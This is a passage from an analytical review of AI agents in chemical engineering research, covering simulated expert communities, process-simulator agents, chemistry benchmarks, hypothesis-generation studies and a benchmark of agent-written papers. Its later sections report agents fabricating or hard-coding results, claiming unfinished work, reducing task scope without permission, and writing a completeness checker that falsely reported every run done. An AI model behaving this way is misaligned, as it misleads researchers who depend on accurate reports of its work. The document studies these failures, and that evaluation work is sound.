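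It is a little odd that the experts need a translator, since the model playing the safety expert was very probably trained on text about battery electrodes too. Much of the misunderstanding may come from giving the agents separate roles and libraries. If so, the collaboration agent is partly fixing a problem that the town's design created, and a single agent with both libraries might never have had it.

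The developers compared the town with and without the collaboration agent. This comparison can show that the extra agent helped, but not that ontology engineering was the reason. A useful control would be a third agent with no knowledge of ontologies that only asked each expert to respond to what the other had said. If conversations improved just as much with this agent, prompting the experts to respond to each other would be a simpler solution.

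### How the developers scored the translations

To measure the collaboration agent's effect, the developers ran the town for another three days and collected 1,200 more rounds. They mixed these with the 1,200 rounds from the run that had libraries but no collaboration agent, and drew 240 at random. Chemical engineering experts scored how well the agents collaborated in these, without knowing which run each round came from. The developers then fine-tuned an LLM on the experts' scores and used it to score the remaining 2,160 rounds.

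Blind scoring by specialists is an improvement on the LLM scores for the libraries. The blinding may have been imperfect, though, because a dialogue in which a third agent translates is easy to recognise unless someone removes that agent's lines. The developers also used all 240 expert scores for training, which left none for checking whether the model's judgements match the experts' on dialogues it hasn't seen.

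There are few human scores for each pair of agents. The seven simulated experts form 21 possible pairs. If every pair talked equally often, the human specialists scored about 11 rounds per pair, with five or six from each run. If scores typically vary by about 10 points from one round to the next on a 100-point scale, the difference between two six-round averages would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, about as large as the biggest gains the developers report.

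Including the rounds that the model scored raises the number of rounds to about 57 per pair in each run and lowers the standard error to about 2 points. Gains of 6 or 7 points would then probably be real, while gains of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance. This estimate is optimistic, because successive rounds of one conversation are not independent and the model may have copied the quirks of a small sample of human scores.

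The developers also ran each version of the town only once. What the agents happened to discuss on the first day could influence many later conversations, and only repeated runs would show how much this affects the scores. The developers nevertheless describe the effect of the collaboration agent as universal and reproducible.

### Recalculating the 10.6-fold difference

The developers report that the collaboration agent helped experts from distant fields 10.6 times as much as experts from similar ones. They call the underlying problem "diminished collaborative efficiency caused by knowledge-base gaps". The table shows the score changes they report for individual pairs.

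| Pair of experts | Developers' grouping | Change in collaboration score |
|---|---|---|
| MDE (molecular design) and PSE (process safety) | Distant | +8.5% |
| MDE and QCE | Distant | +7.9% |
| TME (theoretical mechanisms) and PSE | Distant | +7.8% |
| TME and QCE | Distant | +6.4% |
| ERE and TME | Medium | +2.1% |
| POE and PSE | Medium | +1.9% |
| RME and TME | Close | +0.8% |
| PSE and QCE | Close | −0.5% |

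The 10.6 is 8.5 divided by 0.8. It compares the pair with the largest gain to one close pair, although the developers cite it when discussing whole groups. Their group averages are 7.65% for distant pairs, 2.10% for medium pairs and 0.60% for close ones. Dividing 7.65 by 0.60 gives about 12.8, so 10.6 understates the ratio between the groups.

Neither ratio means much, because the denominator is so close to zero. The two close pairs in the table average only 0.15%, so the close group must include other pairs that did better. Dividing by 0.15% would give a ratio of 51, and dividing by the change for the pair whose score fell would give a negative ratio. The difference between the groups is more informative, with distant pairs gaining about 7 percentage points more than close pairs.

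That gap is large enough to take seriously, but it rests on very few experts. The four distant pairs match each of two experts, MDE and TME, with PSE and QCE, so they all span the same divide, between two agents concerned with molecules and mechanisms and two in or near process safety. A quirk in a single expert's library would affect two of the four results. Establishing a general law about distance between fields would require testing more fields.

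The grouping needs more explanation. RME is close to TME, so one would expect it to be distant from PSE and QCE too. But the four distant pairs in the table average exactly 7.65%, which suggests that the group contains no others. The developers' figure also arranges pairs by highest, medium and lowest improvement. If they formed the groups that way, the distant pairs would have the largest gains by definition. Measuring the overlap between the experts' libraries before the run would have avoided this problem.

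The figure's caption describes the correlation between distance and improvement as inverse, but the text describes it as positive, which fits the numbers.

Part of the pattern also has a simpler possible explanation. If distant pairs started with lower scores, they had more room to improve, and almost any help might have raised their scores more than those of pairs that already worked well together. The collaboration agent would still be useful, but this would suggest an easier rule for using it, which is to bring it in when a conversation is going badly, whatever the experts' fields. The 0.5% drop for PSE and QCE is too small to show that the agent did harm, although the developers suggest that an unnecessary coordinator can get in the way.

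The developers' numbers don't support their conclusion that collaboration improved substantially across all pairs. Most of the town's pairs gained little from the translator. If all 21 pairs took part and only the four in the table were distant, the group averages imply an overall gain of between 2% and 3%.

### The limits that the developers concede

The developers say that Cyber Academia excels at structured problem-solving but still has difficulty with open-ended hypothesis generation and long-term research planning. They also say that current systems might be "far from fully autonomous research communities". This is a considerable concession, because they describe their town as capable of emergent scientific discovery, and choosing a question and following it for months is a large part of what research communities do.

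Even the claim about structured problems goes beyond the evidence, because the developers scored dialogues instead of checking answers. They could have given the simulated experts a hundred chemical engineering problems with known solutions and counted how many the experts solved with and without the libraries. An increase from 40 to 60 correct answers would be much stronger evidence than an increase in a score that includes fluency and speed.

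The developers say that the town's research evolves under its own direction. If so, what the agents learn on the first day should change what they investigate on the third. Evidence of such long-term planning would have to come from a record of one line of work rather than scores for individual rounds. For example, the record might show that the experts calculated how strongly Cu-N₃S₁ binds the intermediates, got a disappointing answer and used it to choose a different site. They would need a verifier to do this, because without one they never find out that an idea has failed.

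## Agents in process simulators and computational chemistry

Agents with a process simulator can quickly find out that a design fails, which the simulated experts in Cyber Academia could not do. Agents that use simulators or quantum-chemistry software have produced many working designs and correct calculations, but most of the working designs are ones that an experienced engineer would already know.

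### What a process simulator checks

A flowsheet is a diagram of a chemical plant's units, such as reactors, pumps and distillation columns, and the streams that connect them. The engineer specifies the feeds and operating conditions, and a process simulator calculates the flow, temperature, pressure and composition of every other stream.

The results must satisfy three sets of equations. The mass balance requires everything that enters a unit to leave it, allowing for reactions, and the energy balance applies the same rule to heat and work. Phase equilibrium determines how a mixture divides between liquid and vapour, and so how well a distillation column can separate it.

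Recycle streams make these equations harder to solve. Suppose a plant receives 100 kmol of gas per hour, its reactor converts half of whatever enters, and a separator sends the unreacted gas back. Many simulators guess the recycle flow, then calculate around the loop repeatedly. If the first guess is zero, 100 kmol/h enters the reactor and 50 comes back, so 150 enters on the next pass, then 175, and the flow eventually settles at 200. The simulation has converged when another pass changes nothing.

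Suppose the feed also contains 1 kmol/h of nitrogen, which doesn't react. The nitrogen can't leave the process, so it builds up and the simulation never converges. An agent that sees this failure can add a purge that releases 2% of the recycle. The nitrogen then levels off at 50 kmol/h, but the purge also removes about 2 kmol/h of A.

A simulator can catch this kind of mistake in any flowsheet, including a new one. But it doesn't check whether the reactions and physical properties it is given are correct, or whether anyone wants the plant.

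### Two agents design separations at BASF

*Context is all you need* (Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-agent system built at the chemical company BASF. A design agent plans the process, and a modelling agent writes it in the input language of Chemasim, BASF's in-house simulator. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The model had seen little or no Chemasim code in training, so the researchers supplied the manual, how-to guides and annotated examples.

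The work goes as follows:

1. A person states the feed, the goal and any limits on temperature or pressure.
2. The design agent uses software tools to calculate boiling points and to find out which liquids don't mix.
3. It works through guiding questions about recycles and the order of the columns, proposes a sequence of units, and writes Python code to estimate the flows.
4. The modelling agent adds one unit at a time to the Chemasim file, runs the simulation after each change and corrects any errors. It gives each column settings that are easy to solve, then replaces them with the required purities.
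5. The modelling agent closes the recycle loops, using the design agent's estimates as starting guesses.

The researchers replaced the names of the substances with letters so that the design agent couldn't draw on a known process. The substances were probably still easy to identify. In one task, the tools returned boiling points of −104 °C, 80 °C and 136 °C at 1 bar, which many chemists would recognise as those of ethylene, benzene and ethylbenzene.

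That task was to make ethylbenzene from the other two. The prompt supplied the reaction conditions and explained that a by-product could be turned back into ethylbenzene. The design agent arranged two reactors and two columns and ran the columns under vacuum to stay below the temperature limit. The simulated flows closely matched the agent's estimates.

Other tasks involved azeotropes, mixtures that boil without changing composition, which ordinary distillation can't separate. For propanol and benzene, the design agent used the standard method of changing the pressure, which changes the azeotrope's composition. One column removes pure propanol and sends the azeotrope to a second column at higher pressure. There, the same mixture is on the other side of the azeotrope, so the column can separate out pure benzene.

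The same method worked for acetone and chloroform, but only with a 120-stage column that returned 40 parts of condensed vapour for every part it drew off. Engineers usually separate this pair by adding a third substance, but the set-up didn't allow that. The simulation converged, although the design would waste a great deal of energy.

To separate water from dioxane, the design agent could add one of two helper substances. It chose benzene because benzene barely mixes with water and is easy to separate from it afterwards. The substances' names were hidden from the agent, so it couldn't take benzene's toxicity into account. A person then asked for a version that used less energy, even if it needed more equipment, and the agent added a column that removes much of the water first. The researchers expect this to cut energy demand by more than 60%. They had prompted the agent towards a design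 that other researchers published in 2022.

The design agent failed at two harder tasks. In the literature, water and pyridine are separated by adding toluene, but the agent never proposed this. For a mixture of propanol, benzene and toluene, the solution was to add extra benzene and recycle it. Even with a hint about recycling pure components, the agent added toluene instead and planned a physically impossible separation. The modelling agent could simulate the harder processes when people planned them properly, so the weak point in early 2026 was the design. Newer models might solve both tasks.

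The system is a pipeline. The software lets the modelling agent send problems back to the design agent, but the researchers barely used this feature, and the modelling agent couldn't repair an impossible plan by itself.

### Rebuilding a plant from a description or drawing

Two other systems start with much more of the design already settled. *CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the construction of a simulation among seven agent roles, with fixed software checks between the stages. One request to the system lists feed mixing, heating, reaction, separation, purge, compression and recycle, and rules out a distillation column. *SKETCH2SIMULATION* (Bahamdan, Hedengren and colleagues, 2026) converts a finished process diagram into a model in Aspen HYSYS, a commercial simulator.

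| System | What the agents receive | What they produce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemasim agents | A feed, a goal and operating limits | A design and its simulation | Three case studies solved, with some prompting; two failed |
| CRAFTS | A written request, usually with a diagram | A simulation of the requested plant | 75 of 82 requests completed; structure scores of 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Sketch2Simulation | A finished diagram | A simulation of the drawn plant | Four of four models ran; structure scores of 0.93 to 1.00 |

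The structure scores measure how well the units, streams and connections match a reference, with 1 for a perfect match. If the model and the reference each have ten streams and share eight, the stream score is 0.8. Sketch2Simulation scored higher, but it copied only four diagrams, which is too few to conclude that it is the better system.

Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt Sketch2Simulation's division of labour with a different language model and tested it on their own 82 requests. It completed 77% of them, but its stream score was only 0.20. Some of the mismatches with the reference may be harmless alternatives, but a simulation can run without matching the plant that someone asked for. In the original Sketch2Simulation work, the model of an aromatics plant ran even though it left out a recycle stream and drew its quench gas from the wrong place.

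The CRAFTS result isn't strong evidence for dividing work among seven roles. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini in every role, the system completed 55% of requests, fewer than the same model completed in three competing arrangements. Their local models completed only 37% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the models in three of the roles probably explains most of the result.

CRAFTS and Sketch2Simulation are both pipelines with loops that repair errors. They mainly save engineers time, as does a similar system in *From Text to Simulation* (2026), which reduced design time by 89% compared with experts working by hand.

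### A clean report on an unfinished ammonia plant

In *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 turned a written brief for an ammonia plant into a simulation, piping diagrams, a layout, a safety study and a cost estimate. The design sessions cost $224 in model fees. Software checked the files against 466 rules, for example that a pipe must have the same diameter in every document.

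To test the rules, a separate agent that hadn't seen them planted 12 faults. The checks identified four. They gave no warning about a valve that had been changed to open when it failed. In another test, an agent had to raise the plant's capacity by 20%. The checks found no errors afterwards, although the agent hadn't enlarged any pipes and 36 would have carried fluid faster than their design limit. The agent reported this itself.

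The simulator couldn't run either of the two methods that the selection software recommended for calculating the high-pressure mixture's physical properties. The agents used a more common equation instead and recorded the decision. The simulation converged, but this doesn't show that the equation is accurate for that mixture.

Of the simulator systems here, this project comes closest to a community, because reviewer agents criticised the designers' work and sent it back 13 times. They found real mistakes, including the use of heat-transfer figures for gases near atmospheric pressure in a part of the plant that runs at 150 bar. But an orchestrating agent assigned the work, and the reviewers used the same model as the designers. Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, argue that such a reviewer isn't truly independent.

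Ammonia from natural gas is also one of the best-documented processes in the field. Schweidtmann warns that a novel process would be harder to check, because the rules encode established practice and might flag a sound new idea as an error.

### Crucible's tests in chemistry software

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents use chemistry software. The benchmark has 1,078 tasks from 18 published datasets and 75 specialised tools. Programs, not LLM judges, mark the answers. Laboratory tasks use simulated robots or yields that chemists have already measured.

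Each of the 14 models worked as a single agent. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 overall with tools and 0.239 without them. Liu and colleagues didn't test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so these scores probably understate what agents can do. The table gives one task from each stage of research.

| Stage | Example task | Best score on it | Commonest failure in the stage |
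|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Propose a molecule that meets set constraints | 0.63 | The molecule doesn't bind to its target as required |
| Make | Plan a synthesis from chemicals on sale | 0.31 | Reaction conditions differ from the reference |
| Test | Calculate an energy to within 1 kcal/mol | 0.81 | The value is outside the tolerance |
| Analyse | Identify a molecule from its spectra | 0.59 | The formula is right but the atoms are connected wrongly |

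The synthesis score counts a route only if it matches the one in a patent. This makes marking reliable, but any other valid route scores zero, even if it is new and better.

The optimisation tasks are closer to research, because the agent chooses experiments one at a time and sees each yield before choosing the next. If *y* is the best yield it finds, *y*_max the best available and *y*_rand the best that random choices would find on average, its score is

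(*y* − *y*_rand) / (*y*_max − *y*_rand)

with a minimum of zero. An agent that reaches 80% when random choices would reach 70% and the maximum is 95% scores 0.4. The best average was 0.46, from a model that ranked twelfth overall.

The stronger models did worse here partly because they tended to make the same choices. In one family of reactions, the three highest-ranked models started with the same two ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst) and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, which gave the highest average yield in most of the tasks. Adding more agents with the same bias wouldn't have helped much.

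Agents also dismissed evidence that didn't fit their expectations. GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might poison a palladium catalyst, dismissed this as speculative and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%. In seven design tasks, the correct answer was that no molecule could meet all the constraints, but the agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts. An agent that proposes new mechanisms would need to be much better at noticing evidence against its ideas.

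### What is routine in computational chemistry

Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026), in *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine*, reviewed 61 agent systems that simulate molecules and materials. Most of the systems appeared in 2026. They class 27 as handling a single calculation and 29 as handling a simulated experiment, in which the agent plans a series of calculations and analyses the results. Four go as far as writing a manuscript. None runs a research campaign, which is a series of connected studies within one project.

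The systems now commonly build molecular structures, simulate their motion and calculate the energies of their electrons. Only 14 deal with transition states, the high-energy arrangements that atoms pass through during a reaction. Transition states largely determine how fast a reaction goes, so they are very important for testing a proposed mechanism.

Dral and colleagues call agents' single calculations pretty robust. Their system, Aitomia, succeeded on 99.6% of simple tasks, but its success rate fell to 70.9% and then 45.6% as tasks demanded more autonomy. Crucible's lower scores fit this pattern, because its agents had to choose a method as well as run it. One agent calculated a reaction barrier of −14 kcal/mol using a method unsuited to a negatively charged molecule, although all six of its calculations finished without trouble.

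Dral and colleagues therefore want evaluators to ask separately whether the agent chose a valid procedure, carried it out correctly and drew conclusions that the calculations support. This is sensible, since a final answer can be right by luck. They have a stake in the field because Dral co-founded the company that develops Aitomia's successor.

### Whether a cheaper design is a discovery

Developers and laboratories often use the word "discovery" for work that mainly makes simulation easier. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026), for example, describes agents that automate an existing simulation method so that more scientists can use it. Automating the method isn't itself a discovery, though it may well lead to new materials.

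The BASF agents have a somewhat better claim to discovery, because the design agent worked out its separations from physical properties. That is evidence of reasoning, but its successful designs use techniques that engineers already know, even if the designs were new to the agent.

An engineer might reply that this is the wrong standard. A plant that makes the same product with less energy is useful even if every unit in it is familiar, and nobody may have tried that arrangement before. Searching for such arrangements also suits agents well, since they can easily compare thousands of flowsheets in a simulator. The reply is right in principle, because a cheaper valid design can be both new and important without any new chemistry.

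The evidence for such designs is still limited. The 60% energy saving at BASF was relative to the agents' own first attempt. *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach* (2025) reports agents that performed almost as well as standard optimisation software on a well-known benzene process, and finished in under 20 minutes, while a grid search took over 10 hours. But the agents were adjusting the settings of a known process, and a grid search is slow because it tries every combination. Schweidtmann's plant would produce ammonia at €688 a tonne, compared with an assumed €439 for imports.

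A convincing test would start from the best published flowsheet for a process and give agents and conventional optimisation software the same physical data and prices. The agents would have to find a cheaper arrangement that does not appear in a prior-art search.

Even then, a large search tends to select designs whose costs the simulator underestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the simulator's cost estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5%. The cheapest-looking design would appear about 16% cheaper than it really is. Recalculating the best few designs with a different set of property equations would expose some of these errors. Laboratory measurements of the mixtures that the chosen design depends on would expose more before anyone paid for a pilot plant.

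## Tests of agents' ideas and of their work on open questions

A simulator can show that a design works, but not whether the question behind it was worth asking. To test whether language models can come up with worthwhile questions, researchers have asked scientists to rate the models' ideas, and in one case paid them to carry the ideas out. In a newer test, working scientists choose the questions, and the papers that agents write in response are graded. The ideas have been rated fairly well before anyone tried them but less well afterward, and the papers have so far done badly.

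### Hypotheses from 121,640 preprints

The largest test of ideas, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), comes from James Evans's group at the University of Chicago. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An LLM extracted from each preprint the puzzle it addressed, the background to that puzzle, and the authors' own hypotheses. For a paper on copper catalysts, the puzzle might be why two sites with the same metal give different products. The researchers then showed 26 LLMs the puzzle and background, but not the authors' hypotheses, and asked each model for as many hypotheses as the authors had proposed.

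They invited the papers' authors to judge five of the results. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist scored one hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it.

Authors know the background to their own papers better than anyone, so they are well placed to spot a hypothesis that makes no sense. But they also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their scores. Only about 5% of the people invited gave usable ratings, although they resembled the rest in age, productivity and citations. Only 3% of the preprints were in chemistry. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and each worked alone in a single round, so the study did not directly test communities of agents.

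### Similar ideas and missing null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the lists were. Ordinary chat models proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, proposed much more varied ones, about as diverse as those of the human authors.

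This weakens the theoretical objection that agents will all make the same guesses, but doesn't remove it. Each model answered only once per paper, so a hundred copies of one reasoning model might still produce the same few answers to a single problem. The measure is also crude, because two hypotheses that propose opposite mechanisms for the same catalyst could look alike if they mention the same things.

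The models differed more clearly from people in how rarely they proposed null hypotheses. A null hypothesis here predicts that an expected effect is absent, for instance that a sulfur atom next to the copper makes no difference to the products. Human authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the human authors did, no model proposed one. The models still proposed fewer than people when given web search or more of the paper's introduction.

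One likely cause is that scientists publish few negative results, so models see few in training. Bao and colleagues also consider whether training to please users is a cause, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more nulls. Some of the gap may also reflect an unfair comparison, since researchers often have preliminary results when they settle on a hypothesis.

People make these bets so rarely that most projects would lose little without them. A general reluctance to conclude that nothing works would do more damage. The agents in the Crucible chemistry tests showed this reluctance when they submitted molecules for tasks that had no valid answer. An agent like that could spend months trying to improve an additive that does nothing.

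### Which ideas scientists would pursue

Scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses that they thought were likely to be true. Each extra point for probability went with 0.31 extra points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as more feasible and more probable but less novel.

Bao and colleagues interpret this as aversion to risk. That may be right, but it's also a sensible way to spend a small laboratory budget. If people use the same preference to select from a large pool of machine-generated ideas, however, chemists might never test an unlikely but correct mechanism, such as the gas-phase one in the earlier example.

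Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the hypotheses, even though they gave them similar ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Willingness differed by only 0.16 points on the nine-point scale between the least and most cited scientists, so this difference probably matters much less than the preference for likely ideas.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

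The Chicago survey didn't ask scientists to rate human hypotheses alongside the AI ones, but an earlier study compared human and AI ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers to write one idea each for better ways to prompt language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. An LLM put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 expert reviewers scored them without knowing which were the agent's. They judged the agent's ideas more novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

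The agent reached this result by writing 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 5% remained after software removed near-duplicates. The model then compared the remaining proposals in pairs to find the best. The earlier catalyst calculation assumed the same 5% share of distinct ideas.

The follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked. It randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the agent's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. New reviewers then scored the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

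| Quality | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas' final lead could be due to chance because there were so few projects. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more is much stronger, and the difference was statistically significant on all four measures. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so even expert ratings of untested ideas are poor evidence about what the research will find.

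Some of the apparently novel ideas also came from earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 machine-written proposals and papers. In 12 cases (24%), the experts found that the method matched earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the earlier authors agreed. The total was 18 (36%) when cases where those authors couldn't be reached were included. The 12 confirmed cases include two of the four sample proposals that Si and colleagues had released. Si and colleagues' software searched an academic index for copies but discarded only about 1% of proposals.

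Gupta and Pruthi had no human proposals for comparison, and a suspicious expert might find uncredited borrowing in some human proposals too. But their result helps explain how reviewers could rate the AI ideas as more novel. A reviewer who hasn't read the source will think a copied idea is original, so a novelty rating can't replace a search of earlier work.

Reasoning models give more diverse answers than older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that they waste fewer guesses. The comparisons are also larger and better designed. *Ideation Arena* (2026) ranks models using more than 6,000 double-blind comparisons by active researchers, and reports that building an agent around a model has very uneven effects on the quality of its ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) mixes 96 LLM proposals with 96 papers from 2026 and asks reviewers to score them blind, partly to learn whether proposals that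 match no published paper are weak or merely unexplored. But newer models' ideas would still need to be tested by carrying them out, because the AI ideas in the older study lost their lead only at that stage.

### LLMs as judges of ideas

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many developers use LLM judges instead. Bao and colleagues gave three LLMs the same instructions as the scientists and compared the scores. The correlation never exceeded 0.35 for any quality, a level at which the judge's scores account for about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores.

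Some of this disagreement comes from the scientists. If two equally informed scientists' ratings of the same hypotheses had a correlation of 0.4, a judge that knew the true merit of every hypothesis would reach a correlation of only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) with either scientist. The best LLM judge's correlation would be a little over half of that maximum. Scientists don't fully agree with themselves either. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which scientists rated the same human-written idea twice to check how their standards had shifted.

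But LLM judges also make errors in a consistent direction, which averaging over more judges won't fix. They gave nearly every hypothesis a score in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ones harshly. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1 and by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scientists' ratings don't support that preference. The novelty scores that LLM judges give to papers from agent communities may have the same bias.

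LLM judges do slightly better when asked to choose between two hypotheses than when asked to score them. They agreed with the scientist 53–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on an easier task in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues. When shown one accepted and one rejected conference submission, it picked the accepted one 71% of the time.

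Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. On pairs of chemistry hypotheses, it agreed with the scientists 63% of the time on novelty, 59% on feasibility and 68% on probability. They point out that their models did better than conference reviewers, who agree with each other 61% of the time, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers were judging whole papers. A version trained only on chemistry ratings agreed with the scientists 48% of the time on feasibility, no better than chance, probably because there were too few ratings to learn from.

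Feasibility is a particular problem in chemistry, where an impractical idea can waste months of laboratory time. *Ideation Arena* tested 14 models as judges and found that they disagreed with experts most persistently about feasibility.

Another approach, used in *HindSight* (2026), is to give an idea generator only papers published before a certain date and then look for matching ideas in later papers. Across 200 ideas, those that an LLM judge rated as more novel were less likely to match, with a rank correlation of −0.29. The judge may have given high ratings to ideas that only sounded new. But an original idea might also go unmatched for years, so the test is better for identifying timely ideas than ones ahead of their time.

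### Fifteen directions from working scientists

A poor paper from an autonomous agent could result from a bad question or bad work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by taking its questions from scientists. Its benchmark, released in October 2026, uses 15 research directions from 10 scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each direction follows up one of the scientist's own papers and, as far as the scientist knows, is unpublished. The directions are in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning, and agents can do all the work on a computer.

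One task concerns interatomic potentials, which are formulas for quickly calculating the forces between atoms. An existing potential uses a hand-designed description of each atom's surroundings. The agent has to replace this description with one learned from data, show that the new potential is at least as accurate for tantalum, and then test the method on other metals. The strongest result would match the old potential's accuracy with half the training data.

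Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks, producing 135 papers. For each task, they received the original paper with its code and data, and a full list of the conditions for success. They could search the internet and had no time limit. Six of the tasks came with eight high-end graphics processors. When an agent stopped early, the researchers restarted it and asked it to check its work, up to five times.

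An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared the paper, code and logs with a list of specific requirements. These fall under three conditions:

- Integrity means that the paper describes what the agent actually did, and its numbers come from the recorded results.
- Completeness means that the agent submitted everything the task asked for, including files such as training logs.
- Sufficiency means that the work meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

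None of the 135 papers met all three conditions. Only one was complete, none was sufficient, and 114 failed on integrity. The table also shows the share of individual requirements that each agent met. The "follow-up" column combines completeness and sufficiency, and the last column counts papers that met at least 90% of the sufficiency requirements.

| Agent | Integrity requirements met | Follow-up requirements met | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Papers close to sufficient, of 15 |
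|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

The most common integrity problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. Only two papers faked results outright, by presenting numbers typed into the code as if the agent had calculated them.

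On the other requirements, 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, 120 departed from the required method and 104 had weak analysis. The judge found that 83 papers missed the scientist's targets but did not fault the other 52 on that count. Many of these agents could get the kind of result the scientist wanted but couldn't produce a paper that others could rely on.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised a problem but wrote it up as a limitation or settled for a weaker solution, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

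In one case, Claude Fable 5 checked its work poorly. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included only one of the settings. It then used the launcher's list to build a program that checked whether every run was complete. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned runs.

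Giving the agents more time probably wouldn't have helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically worked for 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.9, yet Sol's papers were much better. Each agent's longer runs were no more successful than its shorter ones.

### How much the zero means

A score of zero out of 135 overstates how badly the agent did, because a paper counts as failed if the agent misses a single requirement. If a paper has 40 requirements and the agent has an independent 97% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting them all is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%.

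The actual lists are longer. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the benchmark's published judgements and counted 10,638 requirements, or about 79 per paper. An agent would have to meet 99.1% of them to have an even chance of meeting every requirement for a paper. About 18 of the 79 concern integrity. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of these, which would give it a 67% chance of meeting them all for a given paper, and it did so for 11 of 15 papers (73%). It met 83.6% of the other 61, which would give it less than one chance in 50,000 of meeting them all.

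The all-or-nothing rule is reasonable for integrity, since one false claim about an experiment can ruin a paper. It makes less sense for completeness, where a paper can fail because the agent didn't save a plan file before starting. The share of requirements met is therefore a better measure of the agents' ability than the number of papers that meet all of them.

The main results include no papers by people, so they can't show how many human papers would pass, though many probably wouldn't. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. In a fair comparison, graduate students would work on some of the 15 directions, with the same list of requirements and the same judge.

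The scientists also wrote less of the requirements themselves than the benchmark's description suggests. Each scientist supplied a short direction and some criteria, Claude Opus 5 drafted the full task and the list of requirements, and the scientist then corrected the draft. The scientists made 112 edits across the 15 tasks.

To check the LLM judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent wrote each paper. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. Its requirements covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses that the scientists raised, and it agreed with the scientists on 83% of the weaknesses it covered. On general scientific quality, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%.

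This is good evidence that the judge detects most of the problems a scientist would raise, but weaker evidence that it isn't too strict. The comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper on every requirement could have scored well.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as a second judge to regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas the official judge had passed 6. The official judge is the same model as the top-scoring agent and could be biased towards it, but the second judge also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents. The ranking of developers therefore seems more trustworthy than the pass rate.

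### Real numbers in the wrong place

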